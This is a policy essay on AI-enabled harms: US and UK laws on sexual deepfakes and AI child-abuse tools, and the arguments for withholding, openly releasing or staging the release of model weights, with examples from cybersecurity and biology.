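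American laws on sexual deepfakes mostly target the people who make, request or share the images. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws from 44 states and found only five that explicitly addressed technology companies or developers. The California and New York laws concern the platforms and websites where images appear. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act also concerns platforms, and gives them 48 hours to remove an image after a report. The Tennessee, Arkansas and Texas laws mention the technology for making images, although the Texas law does so in an exemption for providers and developers of publicly accessible AI software.

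Tennessee's law covers tools designed to make the prohibited material. Arkansas's law lets the state sue the provider or developer of image technology used to make a deepfake, if the technology lacked reasonable safeguards. A nudification app that nobody has used yet could therefore fall under Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. A general image model with weak safeguards would probably fall under only Arkansas's law, once somebody had used it to make a deepfake.

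Minnesota passed a narrower law in May 2026 that forbids anyone who controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify images with it. Ding and colleagues read the law as covering apps but not the models behind them. A developer could therefore publish an image model's weights without breaking this law, but no one could legally use them to run a nudification service in Minnesota.

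None of the laws that Ding and colleagues map to particular technologies is aimed at tutorials. In Britain, however, possessing a manual on how to sexually abuse children has been an offence since 2015. The Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, extended this offence to guidance on using AI to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of three years. It also created a separate offence of making, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce such images, with a maximum sentence of five years.

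The higher maximum penalty for tools fits the idea that a finished tool helps more people than a manual, though legislators may have had other reasons. The wording about design seems to cover a variant fine-tuned for this purpose, but not the general model it was made from. This limit makes the offence easier to justify, because such a variant has no legitimate use.

Ding and colleagues say that researchers still need to study the indirect effects of such measures. Researchers could use differences between states, for example by comparing visits to nudification sites from Minnesota and neighbouring states before and after Minnesota's law took effect, although some users would probably hide their location.

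### The case for withholding weights

Some people think developers should withhold the weights of powerful models because release is irreversible. When tests leave room for doubt, waiting is safer because a company can still publish the weights later if its fears prove exaggerated.

Publishing weights also gives them to everybody at once, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like an AI company's. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore advises developers to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. Z.ai helped write this advice and publishes weights itself, so the advice goes somewhat against its interests.

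Critics answer that withholding a model prevents outside researchers from examining it properly and defenders from running it on their own systems. Withholding may also do little good if somebody else soon publishes an equivalent, as happened with GPT-2. Leading models now cost far too much for students to copy, but several companies can build them, and some publish the weights.

A delay can be worthwhile even if nobody uses it to prepare. Suppose a model would lead to 1,000 extra victims of deepfake abuse every month. Withholding it for five months would spare 5,000 people, even if a rival then published an equivalent. But if the rival's model were due out in a week, withholding would spare only about 250. The argument for delay is therefore stronger the further a developer is ahead of its rivals.

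### The case for releasing weights and acting on apps

Others would let developers publish weights and act mainly against apps and distribution. A general image model has many lawful uses, whereas a nudification site has an obvious purpose and an operator who can be sued. The operator also depends on hosting companies, payment processors and search engines, any of which can refuse service. Far more people seem to visit these sites than download weights, so a successful measure against the sites would directly affect most users.

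This approach doesn't depend on secrecy, so it doesn't fail when a rival publishes a model. It does require persistence, because people have repeatedly found replacements for forums, variants and attack services after shutdowns. A single removal may gain only weeks, but the authorities can act again, whereas a developer can release weights only once.

Acting against apps and distributors works much less well for stopping skilled people. A ransomware gang can write its own software, and a trained biologist doesn't need a ready-made app. There may be no app or distributor to target, in which case the model weights are one of the few things a developer can still control.

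Lambert defends open weights in cybersecurity on different grounds. In early October 2026 he wrote that if Mythos Preview's weights had come out in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected more attacks, which he called "an acceleration", but no sudden change in the level of risk. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month without much visible harm. He thought this counted against people who had predicted disaster, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin.

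A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed that some people called "Black October", and it included PHP2Shell. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he still largely held his view but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a difficult and expensive change in how companies maintain software. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on a popular web browser, but a criminal would still have had to get people to visit a malicious page.

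His original evidence has a more basic weakness, which is that GLM-5.3 arrived after defenders had spent months using Mythos Preview and other models to fix flaws. The lack of a disaster in September could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the delay worked. It is weak evidence of what would have happened in April, when far more of those flaws were still unfixed. A month is also a short time to judge by, since criminals may take longer to build a new model into their work and victims may not notice a break-in at once.

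### What defenders can do in a few months

A third group would release every powerful model in stages. Their case depends on defenders being able to do something useful before others copy the model, even if nobody can prevent the copying. A staged release can still end with the weights being published. Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then offered hosted access, and published the weights after finishing its safety tests. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends full release for models with acceptable risks, staged or restricted release for those whose risks are tolerable only with extra safeguards, and no release while a model crosses a red line.

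The case for this policy is strongest in software security, because defenders with early access can find and fix flaws before attackers use them. Five months is a useful head start, though probably not long enough to fix everything. It mainly helps organisations that get early access or keep their software up to date. Small companies running old systems may be almost as exposed at the end of the five months as at the start.

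No such fix exists for deepfakes. A few months could give a social network time to add safeguards to its own chatbot, but laws take longer. The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave platforms a year, from May 2025 to May 2026, to prepare for its removal rules. A staged release would have to last at least that long to cover the wait for a similar law to take effect. A shorter delay would still spare some victims, but people targeted afterward would be no better protected.

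Biology is even harder. During the year-long pause in H5N1 research, the US government published a general policy on dangerous research and drafted rules for funding H5N1 studies. It then spent more than a decade revising its approach, with a funding pause in 2014 and new policies in 2017 and 2024. If a biological model's weights were due for release in five months, governments could perhaps tighten existing rules, but they would be unlikely to write and implement new ones in time.
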